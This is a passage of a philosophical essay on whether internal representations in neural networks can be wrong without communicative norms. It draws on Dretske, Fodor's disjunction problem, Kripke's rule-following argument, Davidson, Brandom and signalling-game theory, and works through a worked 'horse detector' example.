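# Whether internal representations in AI systems can misrepresent without communicative norms

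## Internal states, what they are about, and how they can be wrong

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do between input and output, and routinely call them representations. They might say that one pattern of activity represents a horse and another represents the position of the pieces on a board. Familiar representations, such as maps and sentences, can be wrong. If a map shows a lake where there is only a field, it is fairly clear what makes that a mistake. People make maps to inform other people, and users complain when a map is wrong. A communicative norm is a standard of this kind, which exists because speakers, users or a community hold one another to it. No such group exists inside a neural network, so if one of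 its internal states can be wrong about a horse, something else must supply the standard. Philosophers disagree about what that could be and whether it exists.

### What researchers find inside a network

Each unit in a network takes numbers from the previous layer, weights them, adds them up and passes on a single number, its activation. A layer's activations form a list, or vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Researchers also study directions in that space, because a direction can carry information that no single unit carries. An internal state is any such pattern of activity, whether or not it represents anything.

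According to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), early layers in vision networks detect edges and textures, while deeper layers recognise objects and scenes. In language models, some neurons respond to places and others to expressions of time. Researchers call all of these "features", but the word is ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for interpretability researchers, shows that a well-known 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues uses "feature" both for parts of the network and for things outside it, such as a cat's whiskers. The essay recommends two older terms instead. The *vehicle* is the internal state that represents something, and the *content* is what it represents, for example that a horse is present. Researchers are asking about the vehicle when they ask which layer and direction a network uses for horses, and about the content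 when they ask whether it uses them for horses at all or only for brown things with four legs.

Contents also come in different kinds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) relays a warning from the philosopher David Chalmers that loose talk of features obscures whether a state represents an object, a property or a relation. The difference matters for error because "horse" on its own is neither true nor false, and only a content like "there is a horse here" can be wrong.

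Researchers mainly use two tools to find vehicles. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off a network's internal states. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun when given only the network's state for each word in "The cat meows for dinner". Much of this work rests on an assumption whose strong form is that a network represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

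Probing is a correlational method, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out. A successful probe puts an upper limit on the information that the network could use, but doesn't show that the network uses any of it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates the problem with Othello-GPT, a language model that takes in the moves of the board game Othello. Suppose the model kept only a list of the moves. A powerful enough probe could work out the board from that list, and lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the model had done so. To rule this out, researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state to see what changes downstream. When they edited the supposed board state in Othello-GPT, the model's output changed as it should if the model were using that state to keep track of the board.

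An intervention of this sort shows that the network uses a state, but it gives much less evidence of what the state is about. If researchers switch on a suspected horse state while the network processes a picture of an empty field, the network may output "horse". It might do that whether the state was about horses, horse-shaped things, or something stranger.

### Why a representation has to be able to fail

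The philosopher Fred Dretske spent much of his career trying to explain meaning in terms of information, and he held that a successful explanation must allow for error. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, treats beliefs as internal representations. Since beliefs can be false, these representations must be able to misrepresent. He later made the stronger claim, quoted in Egan's *How to think about mental content*, that only a system that can get things wrong has, "in its power to get things right, something approximating meaning".

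In one sense of "means", smoke means fire only if there is a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning. It contrasts the spots on a patient called Colleen, which show that she has measles, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which means the same thing whether she has it or not. Thoughts are like the sentence, because they can keep their meaning when they are false. The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor sees this as Plato's old problem of how false belief is possible. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) says that a solution must separate the conditions that give a symbol its content from the conditions that make it true. If they are the same, the symbol has its content only when it is true.

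In a passage that Adams and Maher quote, John Haugeland linked the possibility of error to having a definite target, since nothing can miss a target that isn't there. To recognise something is to pick out one definite thing, and it is possible to misrecognise it. A mere response can't be mistaken in this way, because it is a response to whatever is there and could equally well be described as a response to any of several things. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, goes further and makes the capacity for error a test that any theory of representation must pass.

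The philosopher Harding (2023) includes the possibility of misrepresentation among the criteria for representation in language models, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out. The paper argues that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures, so a test for whether a state represents does not need to include misrepresentation. This is an objection to using error as a diagnostic, and anyone who accepts it still needs to explain what makes a representation wrong when it is.

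### The horse detector in numbers

Suppose researchers nickname an internal state of an image network the "horse detector". They show the network 1,000 images: 100 of horses, 10 of cows at night and 890 of other things. The state fires for every horse and every cow at night, and for nothing else. Most people would call this a good horse detector that makes ten mistakes.

The simplest theory of content has a state represent whatever it correlates with best. One common measure of correlation is mutual information. For a state R and a condition S it is

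I(R; S) = H(S) − H(S | R),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about S beforehand, in bits, and H(S | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows whether the state fired.

Horses appear in a tenth of the images, so the uncertainty about "horse" starts at 0.47 bits. When the state does not fire, there is certainly no horse. When it fires, the chance of a horse is 100 in 110, or about 0.91, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. The state fires for 11% of the images, so the remaining uncertainty averages about 0.05 bits across all images, and the state carries about 0.42 bits about "horse". For "horse or cow at night", the uncertainty starts at 0.50 bits and the state removes all of it.

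| Candidate content | Chance that it holds when the state fires | Mutual information with the state |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.91 | 0.42 bits |
| Cow at night | 0.09 | 0.03 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 1.00 | 0.50 bits |

So the theory selects "horse or cow at night", and the ten mistakes no longer count as mistakes, because each of those cows is a horse or a cow at night. This is called the disjunction problem. Widening the content to include whatever caused the state removes any apparent error.

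The result does not depend on the numbers chosen. The state fires in 11% of the images, so its entropy is 0.50 bits, which is the most information anything can share with it. A content that lists exactly the circumstances in which the state fires will always share that much, and a yes-or-no content that leaves some of them out will share less. Searching for the best correlate therefore means searching for the reading on which the state is never wrong. Fodor says of theories like this that "there is no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation", since correlations can only be stronger or weaker.

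Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a perfect horse detector from its opposite. A state that fired for the 900 images without horses, but not for the 100 with them, would carry as much information about "horse" as the detector does. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a related point about two people, one of whom keeps misjudging where things are. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents the locations, even though the statistical link between stimulus and internal state can be equally good in both people.

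Dretske's definition of information is stricter than mutual information, but it doesn't explain misrepresentation either. A signal carries the information that a horse is present only if the probability of a horse, given the signal, is 1. Here it is 0.91, so the detector never carries the information that there is a horse, even with a horse in plain view. It does carry the information that there is a horse or a cow at night. Dretske allows background conditions to be held fixed, and if we fix daylight, the probability rises to 1. But then the definition no longer covers the cow at night, which is the case we need to explain. Dretske acknowledged this limit, writing that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

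### Attempts to rescue the correlation account

Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) uses mutual information to explain how a concept can misrepresent. On this proposal, a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever caused it on a given occasion. If the candidates are "horse" and "cow at night", horse wins by 0.91 to 0.09, and the ten cows count as errors. But if "horse or cow at night" is added as a third candidate, it beats both, so the cows no longer count as errors. One could exclude it because English has a word for horses and none for horses-or-cows-at-night, but that is a fact about English speakers, and relying on it would introduce a communicative norm.

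Dretske proposed that learning determines a state's content. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until some structure in her head responds to birds. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure misrepresents. Fodor's objection applies directly to the horse detector. Suppose the training images included horses and no cows at night. If such a cow had appeared, the state would presumably have fired for it, since it fires for such cows now. On this reasoning, training linked the state to "horse or cow at night" all along. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected that response. Fodor replies that the teacher's intentions then set the standard, and a theory meant to explain content in physical terms can't rely on intentions.

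Another repair counts only what sets off the state in normal conditions, such as good light. But even if the state means "horse" by day, this repair needs a further argument to show that it still means "horse" at night, when other things set it off. It is also not obvious which conditions are normal. Fodor considers a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. Nothing about the coin determines which temperature its diameter represents and which is a background condition. A thermometer doesn't raise this problem, because we know what it is for. Fodor concludes that we can distinguish normal from stray firings only where there is a purpose to base the distinction on.

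The encyclopedia entry reports that no solution is generally accepted, and that a recurring objection to the proposed solutions is that they assume the notion of meaning they set out to explain. The *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* suggest that the disjunction problem may also be broader than the problem of error. For example, the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of dogs when no dog is present. That thought isn't a mistake, but a causal theory still has to exclude the question from the thought's content.

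Machine learning research faces the same problems wherever it infers content from correlations. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise them against the claim that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality, which is based on how similarly different models arrange the same inputs. Two networks could have matching states that fire for the same 110 of the 1,000 images, and the match would not show whether ten of those firings were errors. Landau and Keren also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows with model size. A bigger network therefore has more candidates for "best correlate", some of them accidental. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this growth, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

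### Santa Claus and the flat Earth

The horse detector at least has a hundred horses to anchor what it represents. In their dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen add two cases with no such anchor.

Santa Claus does not exist, so no internal state correlates with his presence. A language model surely has some activity associated with Santa, but that activity correlates with stories, songs and men in costume. The correlation account would therefore give the state a content like "this text is about Santa", which is true nearly every time the state fires. One commenter on the dialogue accepts roughly this result. Somebody who thinks that Santa is green and furry and hates fun will make bad predictions about what other people say, and in that sense has the legend wrong. This seems to explain mistakes about the legend, but it does not obviously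 explain the mistake of a child who thinks that a man is coming down the chimney.

The Earth exists, but the claim that it is flat is always false, so a state for "the Earth is flat" has no correct firings that incorrect ones could deviate from. In a language model, such a state would probably occur with texts whose writers believe that the Earth is flat. If its content were instead "this writer believes that the Earth is flat", it would be true of them, so changing the content again removes the error. Petersen is looking for a state that is wrong "by its own lights". He compares a model that outputs the false sentence to a false statement on Wikipedia, which misrepresents only through the people who read it. The sentence may still be a perfectly good prediction of the next word.

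### Wrong output, wrong state, wrong label

Saying that a network "got it wrong" can mean three different things. Suppose the network's task is to name the animal in front of it, and it outputs "horse" when shown a cow at night. In the first sense, the output is wrong by the standard of the task, which people set.

Whether the detector was wrong is a separate question from whether the network's output was wrong. A later layer might pick up the horns and overrule the detector, so that the network outputs "cow" although the detector fired. Another commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue raises this possibility and warns that a fault in one component need not be a fault in the model as a whole. The reverse can also happen, when the detector doesn't fire but a later part of the network produces "horse" anyway. In other cases the internal state and the output are both wrong. *How Causal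 Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that treats two different inputs as the same and then outputs the wrong label. It seems natural to say that this internal misrepresentation helps explain the wrong label.

The remaining complaint is about the researcher. A tool for finding vehicles may return a direction that overlaps with the one the network uses for horses but also responds to darkness. That direction will fire for cows at night even if the network's own vehicle does not. The same commenter calls this mismeasurement and gives the example of a "cat" feature that lights up for raccoons, perhaps only because of how the tool was built. Or the researcher may find the right vehicle and misname it. If the later layers use it only as a sign that a large animal is standing in the road, and treat the ten cows just as they treat the horses, then "horse" was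 a poor label and nothing in the network failed. A third commenter says that in such cases generally the label was too narrow, and that "looks like a horse" would have fitted every firing. This is the disjunction problem recast as advice to researchers, and we cannot tell from the record of 110 firings in 1,000 images whether the advice is right.

### What could set the standard

Dretske used a map to show how misrepresentation becomes possible. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker made a mistake and the place is dry, because people gave blue ink that job. The ink has derived content, which means that it has its meaning only because of outside interpreters or conventions, as do the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction. Content is intrinsic if a state has it whether or not anyone interprets the state. Nobody gave the horse detector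 a job in the way that map-makers give one to ink, and people nicknamed it only later, after looking at when it fired. What, other than communicative norms, could make the state wrong about the cow?

On one view, an internal state cannot be wrong without communicative norms, because error requires a shared practice of correction. The detector is then wrong only in a derived sense, as ink on a page can be wrong because of how people use it. A second view finds communication inside the network, where one part sends signals that another part acts on, and bases the standard for error on how that signaling works. A third view appeals to history, so that the state is wrong when it fails to do what training shaped it to do, much as a heart can fail to pump. A fourth appeals to what the system does next, so that the state is wrong if it leads the network to predict a horse and later input shows a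 cow. On a fifth view, the state is wrong when it takes a value that the function or algorithm being computed would not assign to that image.

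## The view that error requires a shared practice of correction

Some philosophers think a standard of correctness exists only where people hold one another to it. If they are right, the horse detector is wrong about the ten cows only in the derived sense in which ink on a map is wrong. They start with human beings and ask what could make even a person's judgement wrong if there were nobody else to check it.

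### A diary that nobody else can check

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever she has a certain sensation. Nobody else can tell when she has it, and she gave the sign its meaning only by concentrating on the sensation and resolving to use "S" for it. One day she wonders whether today's sensation is the same one. She can consult her memory, but this only gives her another impression that it is the same. Wittgenstein writes that in such a case "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and so it makes no sense to talk about being right. He compares this check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that the first is accurate.

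If the diarist wrote "horse" on seeing an animal, a neighbour could look at the same animal and tell her it was a cow. Without something like the neighbour, there is no difference between the entry seeming right and being right. The horse detector appears to be in the diarist's position. If all we can consult is whether the state fired, there is no difference between its firing and its firing correctly.

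Finding a cow in the field shows that the state was wrong only if something has already settled that it should fire for horses alone, rather than for horses and also for cows at night. This is so even though a cow, unlike a private sensation, is something anybody with a torch can check.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), argues that no fact about an individual alone could settle a question like this, even in arithmetic. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so there is some such limit for everyone, and Kripke chooses a low one for convenience. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

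x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

On this definition, 68 quus 57 is 5. If you meant quus in the past, 5 fits what you meant and 125 is a mistake. The sceptic asks what fact about you made it true that you meant plus, without questioning your arithmetic.

Your past answers fit both functions. A general instruction you gave yourself, such as to put two heaps of marbles together and count the result, doesn't settle which one you meant, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as he reinterpreted "plus", so that it means counting normally unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles. Kripke objects that your disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle it either, because the sceptic asked what you *should* answer and a disposition determines only what you will answer. Dispositions are also finite, since some numbers are so long that you would die before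 you had taken them in. And people are disposed to make mistakes. If you regularly forget to carry a digit, your dispositions match some function other than addition, and a theory that defines your meaning by them will count every slip as correct, which is the disjunction problem in arithmetical form.

Kripke also considers whether a machine could embody addition and so settle the matter. A real calculator has a largest number it can handle, and its parts can slip or melt. If we look only at the physical device, we can treat it as a faulty adding machine or as a perfect machine for whatever function it computes, faults included. We call some outputs malfunctions because we know what the designer wanted. The horse detector seems similar. Its weights determine that it fires for the ten cows, but nothing in the weights marks those firings as errors.

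Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, stops looking for the missing fact and asks when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. They say so when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop saying so if she starts answering 5. None of this applies to a person considered entirely in isolation. Kripke thinks we can still credit Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with following rules, because we can apply our tests to him. We can also apply our tests to the horse detector, but then we are the ones supplying the standard of correctness.

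### Two observers and one animal

In essays including *The Second Person* (1992), Donald Davidson argues that other people help determine what a thought is about. A dog that salivates when a bell rings could be responding to the bell, to the vibrating air near its ears, or to the activity of its own nerves, since all of these occur every time. If a second creature responds to both the bell and the dog, the two creatures' responses have the bell as a common cause, but not the air at either creature's ears. Davidson calls this triangulation. The horse detector raises the same question of which cause it responds to, because a horse, the light reaching the camera and a pattern of pixels all precede its firing.

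Triangulation also leaves room for error. Two creatures that usually respond together may come to expect this of each other, but sometimes only one will respond. Davidson doesn't think this mismatch is enough, because neither creature need think that one of them is wrong. He holds that nobody can have beliefs without the idea that a belief may be false, and that this idea comes only from interpreting what others say. Two image networks watching the same field would not meet this demanding condition. If both fired for the cow, their agreement would not make it a horse, and if only one fired, neither would treat the difference as something to resolve.

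Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), gives correction an even larger role. He compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but the person's claim commits her to other claims, such as that the thing is coloured, and rules out that it is green. She and her listeners keep track of what each has committed to and whether they are entitled to it, much as players keep score in a game. If she says "That's a horse" and the animal turns out to have horns, her listeners will expect her to withdraw the claim or explain it.

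On Brandom's account, an error shows up in how one person describes another's beliefs. A listener who says "She believes of that cow that it is a horse" uses "that it is a horse" to report her commitment and "that cow" to express his own. From his point of view, she is wrong because the two commitments conflict. A third person may hold him to account for calling it a cow.

Someone might reply that the horse detector has connections of this kind too, since its firing may make a later "mammal" state more active and a "cow" state less active. Brandom would regard these as causal links, like the parrot's training. A person who calls the animal a horse is committed to denying that it is a cow, even if they fail to deny it. But if the detector fires and the "cow" state stays active, we learn only that the causal link was weaker than we thought.

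### Maps, models and a salt shaker

The dependence on people is much less controversial for artefacts. Philosophers of science have long asked what makes an equation or a diagram a model of something. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes the dominant position, that we can learn about a target from a model only if the model represents it. Whether and how deep networks represent their targets is now in dispute.

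The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any theory of scientific models to allow for misrepresentation. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom is still a model of the atom, even though it is inaccurate. The theory must also address models of things that don't exist, such as the ether and phlogiston, which raise the Santa Claus problem within science.

Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen propose that all such representation derives from the mind. A salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone at the dinner table stipulates that it does. The proposal easily allows for misrepresentation, since people can stipulate anything, but this freedom is also its weakness. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty thought that "glory" could mean "a nice knockdown argument" because he had decided that it did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is doubtful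 that deciding what a word means is enough to give it that meaning, and similar doubts arise for models. The stipulation also gives the diners no way to learn about Madagascar from the salt shaker.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, distinguishes misrepresentation from misuse. A map of Lisbon with a street missing misrepresents Lisbon. A tourist who tries to navigate Brussels with it is misusing it, but the map still represents Lisbon. If the user's intentions determined what the map was about, it would be a very inaccurate map of Brussels. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use determine what a representation is about. Makers, institutions or long practice can establish these norms. Misuse is possible because a user can break the norms, and misrepresentation is possible because a map that people are supposed to use for Lisbon may still be inaccurate.

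### What a language model is a model of

Ruyant then applies the competing accounts to large language models. On content-based accounts, a model represents something that it resembles, and the obvious candidate is the structure of natural language. Manning and colleagues (2020) found some evidence for this resemblance in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They found that some of its components track grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object, and that distances between its word vectors match distances in linguists' syntactic trees. But a language model contains much besides grammar, including facts such as Pluto's removal from the list of planets in 2006. Its makers also filter out insults and sexual content, then fine-tune it to behave like an assistant. Ruyant thinks the resulting model resembles a mixture of too many things for resemblance to determine what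 it represents.

On intention-based accounts, a language model might represent language because its users assume that it resembles language, even if it doesn't. Ruyant compares this with a hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay. Its users need not understand fluid mechanics, but they can specify that the water should flow as it does in the bay. Few users of a language model could specify a comparable respect in which its billions of parameters resemble English.

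Users might instead interpret only a model's input and output text. When a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output could stand for a kind of astronomical body or for an English word. Ruyant argues that it stands for the word, because models process text in fragments, such as "und-es-ired", and a fragment of a word does not stand for a fragment of the thing. Developers also train the models on text and describe them as models of language. He admits that these reasons are debatable. If they hold, people who consult a chatbot about Venus as if it were describing the planet are misusing it. An account based on users' intentions cannot accommodate this kind of misuse.

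Ruyant therefore adopts a norm-based account. A language model represents a class of *appropriate* texts, which its makers define by selecting data and fine-tuning the model. A conversation with a chatbot is an imagined example of such a text. If the chatbot outputs "the Earth is flat", it has not misrepresented the Earth, because it was not representing the Earth, so Ruyant doesn't regard confabulation as a defect. But he includes factual constraints among those that make a text appropriate, so the false sentence could still misrepresent the class of texts that the makers had in mind. Elsewhere he allows for this kind of error, suggesting that models may always misrepresent the helpful and harmless texts their makers intend.

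All of these norms apply to the model as a whole and to its text. Nobody uses the model's thousands of internal states the way people use a map. On a norm-based account, an internal state would seem to get its own standard only when somebody starts using it, for instance by attaching a probe to the horse detector and sounding an alarm when the detector fires.

### Lucie's credit score

Contents can also come from outside a system without depending on its present users. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) tells the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, with its ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, but this doesn't answer her question. It then explains that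 the programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, adjusting its weights until its outputs came close to those scores. With different data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who hold that content depends partly on things outside the system. To explain what "high risk" means, they start from Kripke's account of names. Somebody gives a person a name, others pick it up, and the name still refers to that person even if later speakers have many false beliefs about him. Among humans, this chain depends on each speaker's intention to use the name as others do, and SmartCredit presumably has no such intention. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more abstract version that doesn't require a human mind at every link. On this version, SmartCredit's score concerns credit risk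 because its causal history connects it to assessments of credit risk. They also appeal to function to explain how the system applies "high risk" to Lucie rather than merely containing a label and a name.

This supports only part of the communicative view. The assessors had a shared practice with its own standards, and SmartCredit got its subject matter from them. But if everyone at the bank later came to believe that the score measured honesty, its causal history would still connect it to credit risk. Facts independent of their beliefs would fix the score's content, so they could all be wrong about it.

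Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network that outputs 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. A defender of the communicative view can say this is because nobody accepts, disputes or acts on 13,483, as customers and staff do with a score of 550.

### Whether AI representations are a different kind of thing

Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, say that we learn what representation is from conventional things such as maps, diagrams and written language. They warn that difficulties arise when we carry over assumptions about these to brains or AI systems. The special issue they introduce includes *Mental, Scientific, and Artificial Representations* (2026), in which Nina Poth and Annika Schuster reject the common assumption that representations in AI are of the same kind as those in cognitive science or scientific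 modelling. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Poth and Schuster argue that the concept used in AI differs fundamentally from the other two in semantic content, use and the ability to misrepresent.

If this is right, neither Ruyant's conclusions about models nor conclusions about animal minds will apply to the horse detector without further argument. A difference in the ability to misrepresent could mean that AI representations cannot be wrong at all, or that they can be wrong by some other standard. Sprevak and Fallon do not specify which view Poth and Schuster defend. The difference in use is easier to illustrate. According to *Use and usability*, computer scientists mostly want representations that help a system perform its task. A state can do that without being accurate. For example, a horse detector that also fires for cows may be useful to someone driving at night.

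Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo take the opposite side in the same special issue. They argue that language models have intrinsic content as well as derived content, and don't need a body or senses to have it. Extending this to the horse detector would require a standard of correctness that doesn't come from an interpreter, and Kripke's sceptic denies that any such standard exists.

### One network with two jobs

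Suppose an engineer copies the image network, producing two networks with identical weights and the same training history. A stud farm uses one to find escaped horses, and a road authority uses the other to warn drivers about large animals. Both users have wired an alarm directly to the horse detector. Each network receives the same 1,000 images as before. Suppose also that 40 of the 890 images of "other things" show cows in daylight, for which the detector does not fire. There are no other large animals.

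| | Stud farm, looking for horses | Road authority, looking for large animals |
|---|---|---|
| Images that should set off the alarm | 100 | 150 |
| Images that do | 110 | 110 |
| False alarms | 10 cows at night | None |
| Misses | None | 40 cows in daylight |

The activations are the same in both networks, yet no image counts as an error at both organisations. A defender of the communicative view would expect this, because the organisations hold the alarm to different standards and, on this view, there is no further fact about what the detector "really" represents.

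But it is unclear whose standards count. If the makers built the network to find horses and recommended it for nothing else, Ruyant could say that the road authority is misusing it. The network's responses to the ten cows would then be errors in both places, at least until the new use became entrenched. Cappelen and Dever's account of SmartCredit also suggests that both networks have the same content, because they share a causal history.

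The example also shows a drawback of the communicative view, which makes it hard to explain the false alarm by saying that the detector misrepresented a cow as a horse. The road authority's detector responds to the same cow in the same way and, on this view, misrepresents nothing. A defender can reply that the activations alone cause the alarm, and that we are evaluating a firing when we call it an error. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a third copy of the network, running on a test machine that nobody uses, never makes an error. It also implies that researchers could examine every activation in a network and still be unable to tell which were errors.

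### When everyone mistakes the cow

Paul Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), argues that a community is no better placed than an individual to set the standard for correct use. His example is a cow that looks like a horse on a dark night, which most people would call a horse. If the correct use of "horse" is whatever use the community is disposed to make of it, the word covers such cows and nobody has made a mistake. Communities are also finite. Some numbers are too long for all of humanity to add, and a version of quus that departs from addition only for those numbers fits everyone's dispositions as well as plus does.

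Kripke describes when people are entitled to call an answer right. He does not define rightness as agreement, so he would not accept that 125 is correct *because* everyone gives that answer. This avoids the objection, but it also means that he has told us only when we would call the horse detector wrong, not what makes it wrong.

Brandom has a better answer, because he doesn't give the community's verdict any special authority. One person with a torch can claim that everyone else has mistaken a cow for a horse and challenge them to justify themselves, and others can challenge her, since she might be mistaken too. The test is whether people assess one another correctly, and Brandom accepts that this is itself a normative question. He doesn't try to reduce norms to dispositions at any level. But that weakens the case against his rivals. If he can take it as basic that speakers assess one another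 correctly or incorrectly, he needs a further reason to forbid others from taking it as basic that an eye or a trained network can work correctly or incorrectly.

### Animals that get things wrong

Some apparent errors involve no communication. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of a piece of rope that triggers someone's mental representation of a snake. Presumably the same thing could happen to a monkey.

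Tyler Burge develops this objection at length in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Vision scientists explain how animals see by attributing to them states that can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge emphasizes perceptual constancies. As an object moves away, its image on the retina shrinks, but many animals still respond to it as an object of the same size. Their visual systems therefore track the object and not just the stimulation of the retina, and they can represent its size inaccurately. Burge thinks Davidson requires too much, because an animal can be in an inaccurate state without thinking that the state might be inaccurate.

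Eckhard Hess (1956) fitted newly hatched chicks with goggles whose prisms shifted everything they saw about seven degrees to one side. The chicks pecked to that side of their target. After a few days their pecks were closer together, but no closer to the target. The natural explanation is that their visual systems represented the target in the wrong place, even though no other chick corrected them.

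Davidson's best reply concerns a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks at the wrong tree. We would say the dog believes the cat went up that oak, which may also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. Davidson asks which of these descriptions belongs in the dog's belief, and thinks there is no good answer without language. This seems to be a problem for attributing beliefs about oaks to dogs. It is less of a problem for Burge, because the perceptual states he describes have much simpler contents. We can say that a chick has the direction wrong without knowing whether it can think about food.

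The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin would deny that the chick represents anything. According to the summary Stephen Downes quotes on his blog, they hold that cognition doesn't essentially involve content, which enters only with social and linguistic practices. They also doubt that anyone can give a non-circular explanation of how content could arise in nature without those practices. They can accept that the chick's beak misses the target, but not that a false representation made it miss. They must therefore find another way to state vision science's explanation of the seven degrees.

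Burge's objection makes it hard to claim that *all* error depends on communication, but it doesn't show that the horse detector is like a chick's eye. A chick that keeps missing will go hungry, while nothing comparable happens to the network. Even for animals, philosophers disagree about exactly what a perceptual state has the function of indicating.

### Whether correction already requires thought

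When a farmer tells a child "No, that's a cow", he has to recognise the cow and understand that the child called it a horse. Both involve representations, and he could be wrong about either. If these representations too can be wrong only because other people correct him, those people need representations of their own, and the explanation never ends. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws on a version of this argument from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. We explain how signs represent by appealing to the mental representations of the people who use them, so we can't explain mental representations by appealing to people again. Callender and Cohen's account of the salt shaker has the same gap, since it derives the shaker's content from a mind but leaves the mind's content unexplained.

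Davidson replies that thought and language depend on each other and emerge together. This stops the regress, but it makes it difficult to understand how a child, or our species, ever began to acquire them. Davidson concedes that we have no good vocabulary for describing creatures that are partway to having thought and language.

Brandom tries to begin with something simpler than thought. He imagines a community whose members beat anyone who tries to enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from the right kind of tree. By beating an intruder, they treat what he did as incorrect, even if they have no words for it. But they might also beat someone who had the right leaf, and Brandom then needs to explain what makes that beating a mistake. The example also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to use it to exclude machines. If creatures can correct one another without already having thoughts,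 it is unclear why they have to be people, or even whole organisms. In the theory of signalling games, a sender and a receiver can be two parts of a single system.

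## The view that signals between parts of a system are enough

The theory of signalling games offers a middle position, in which an internal state can be wrong only if one thing produces it and another acts on it. Neither has to be a person, intend anything or belong to a community, so two layers of a network might qualify.

### One if by land

David Lewis wrote *Convention* (1969) to defend the idea of conventions of meaning against W. V. Quine's attack. According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith's *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020), Lewis started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. In Lewis's model, a sender sees the state of the world but can only send signals, while a receiver sees only the signals but can act. Both parties' payoffs depend on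 whether the act suits the state. Godfrey-Smith, in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, describes this as a division of labour in which the sender acts as the receiver's eyes and the receiver as the sender's hands.

The code would work just as well with one lantern for sea and two for land, as long as both parties switched. Each version is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only their own rule. What one lantern means depends on which equilibrium the parties are in.

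Lewis assumed that the parties choose their rules rationally and have common knowledge of the situation. In books published in 1996 and 2010, Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple trial-and-error learning. Senders and receivers whose rules happen to fit together get better payoffs, so those rules become more common, and a code can emerge without anyone agreeing to it or understanding it. Vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, are a popular example.

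If this approach works, it could stop the regress that troubles the communicative view, where the representations of the people doing the correcting need correctors of their own. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, notes that philosophers usually explain signals by the intentions and beliefs of those who use them. If signals can have content without minds, we might reverse this and explain mental representation as signalling inside the head. Birch gives this possibility as a motivation for his work but doesn't attempt the explanation.

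### When a signal misleads

Suppose that land and sea are equally likely, and that the lookout sometimes misjudges the route in fog. He shows one lantern in 90% of the land cases and 10% of the sea cases. Seeing one lantern therefore raises the probability of land from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of sea from 0.5 to 0.1. Skyrms takes a signal's *informational content* to be the list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the states. He measures each change by the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

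land: log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ +0.85 bits

sea: log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits

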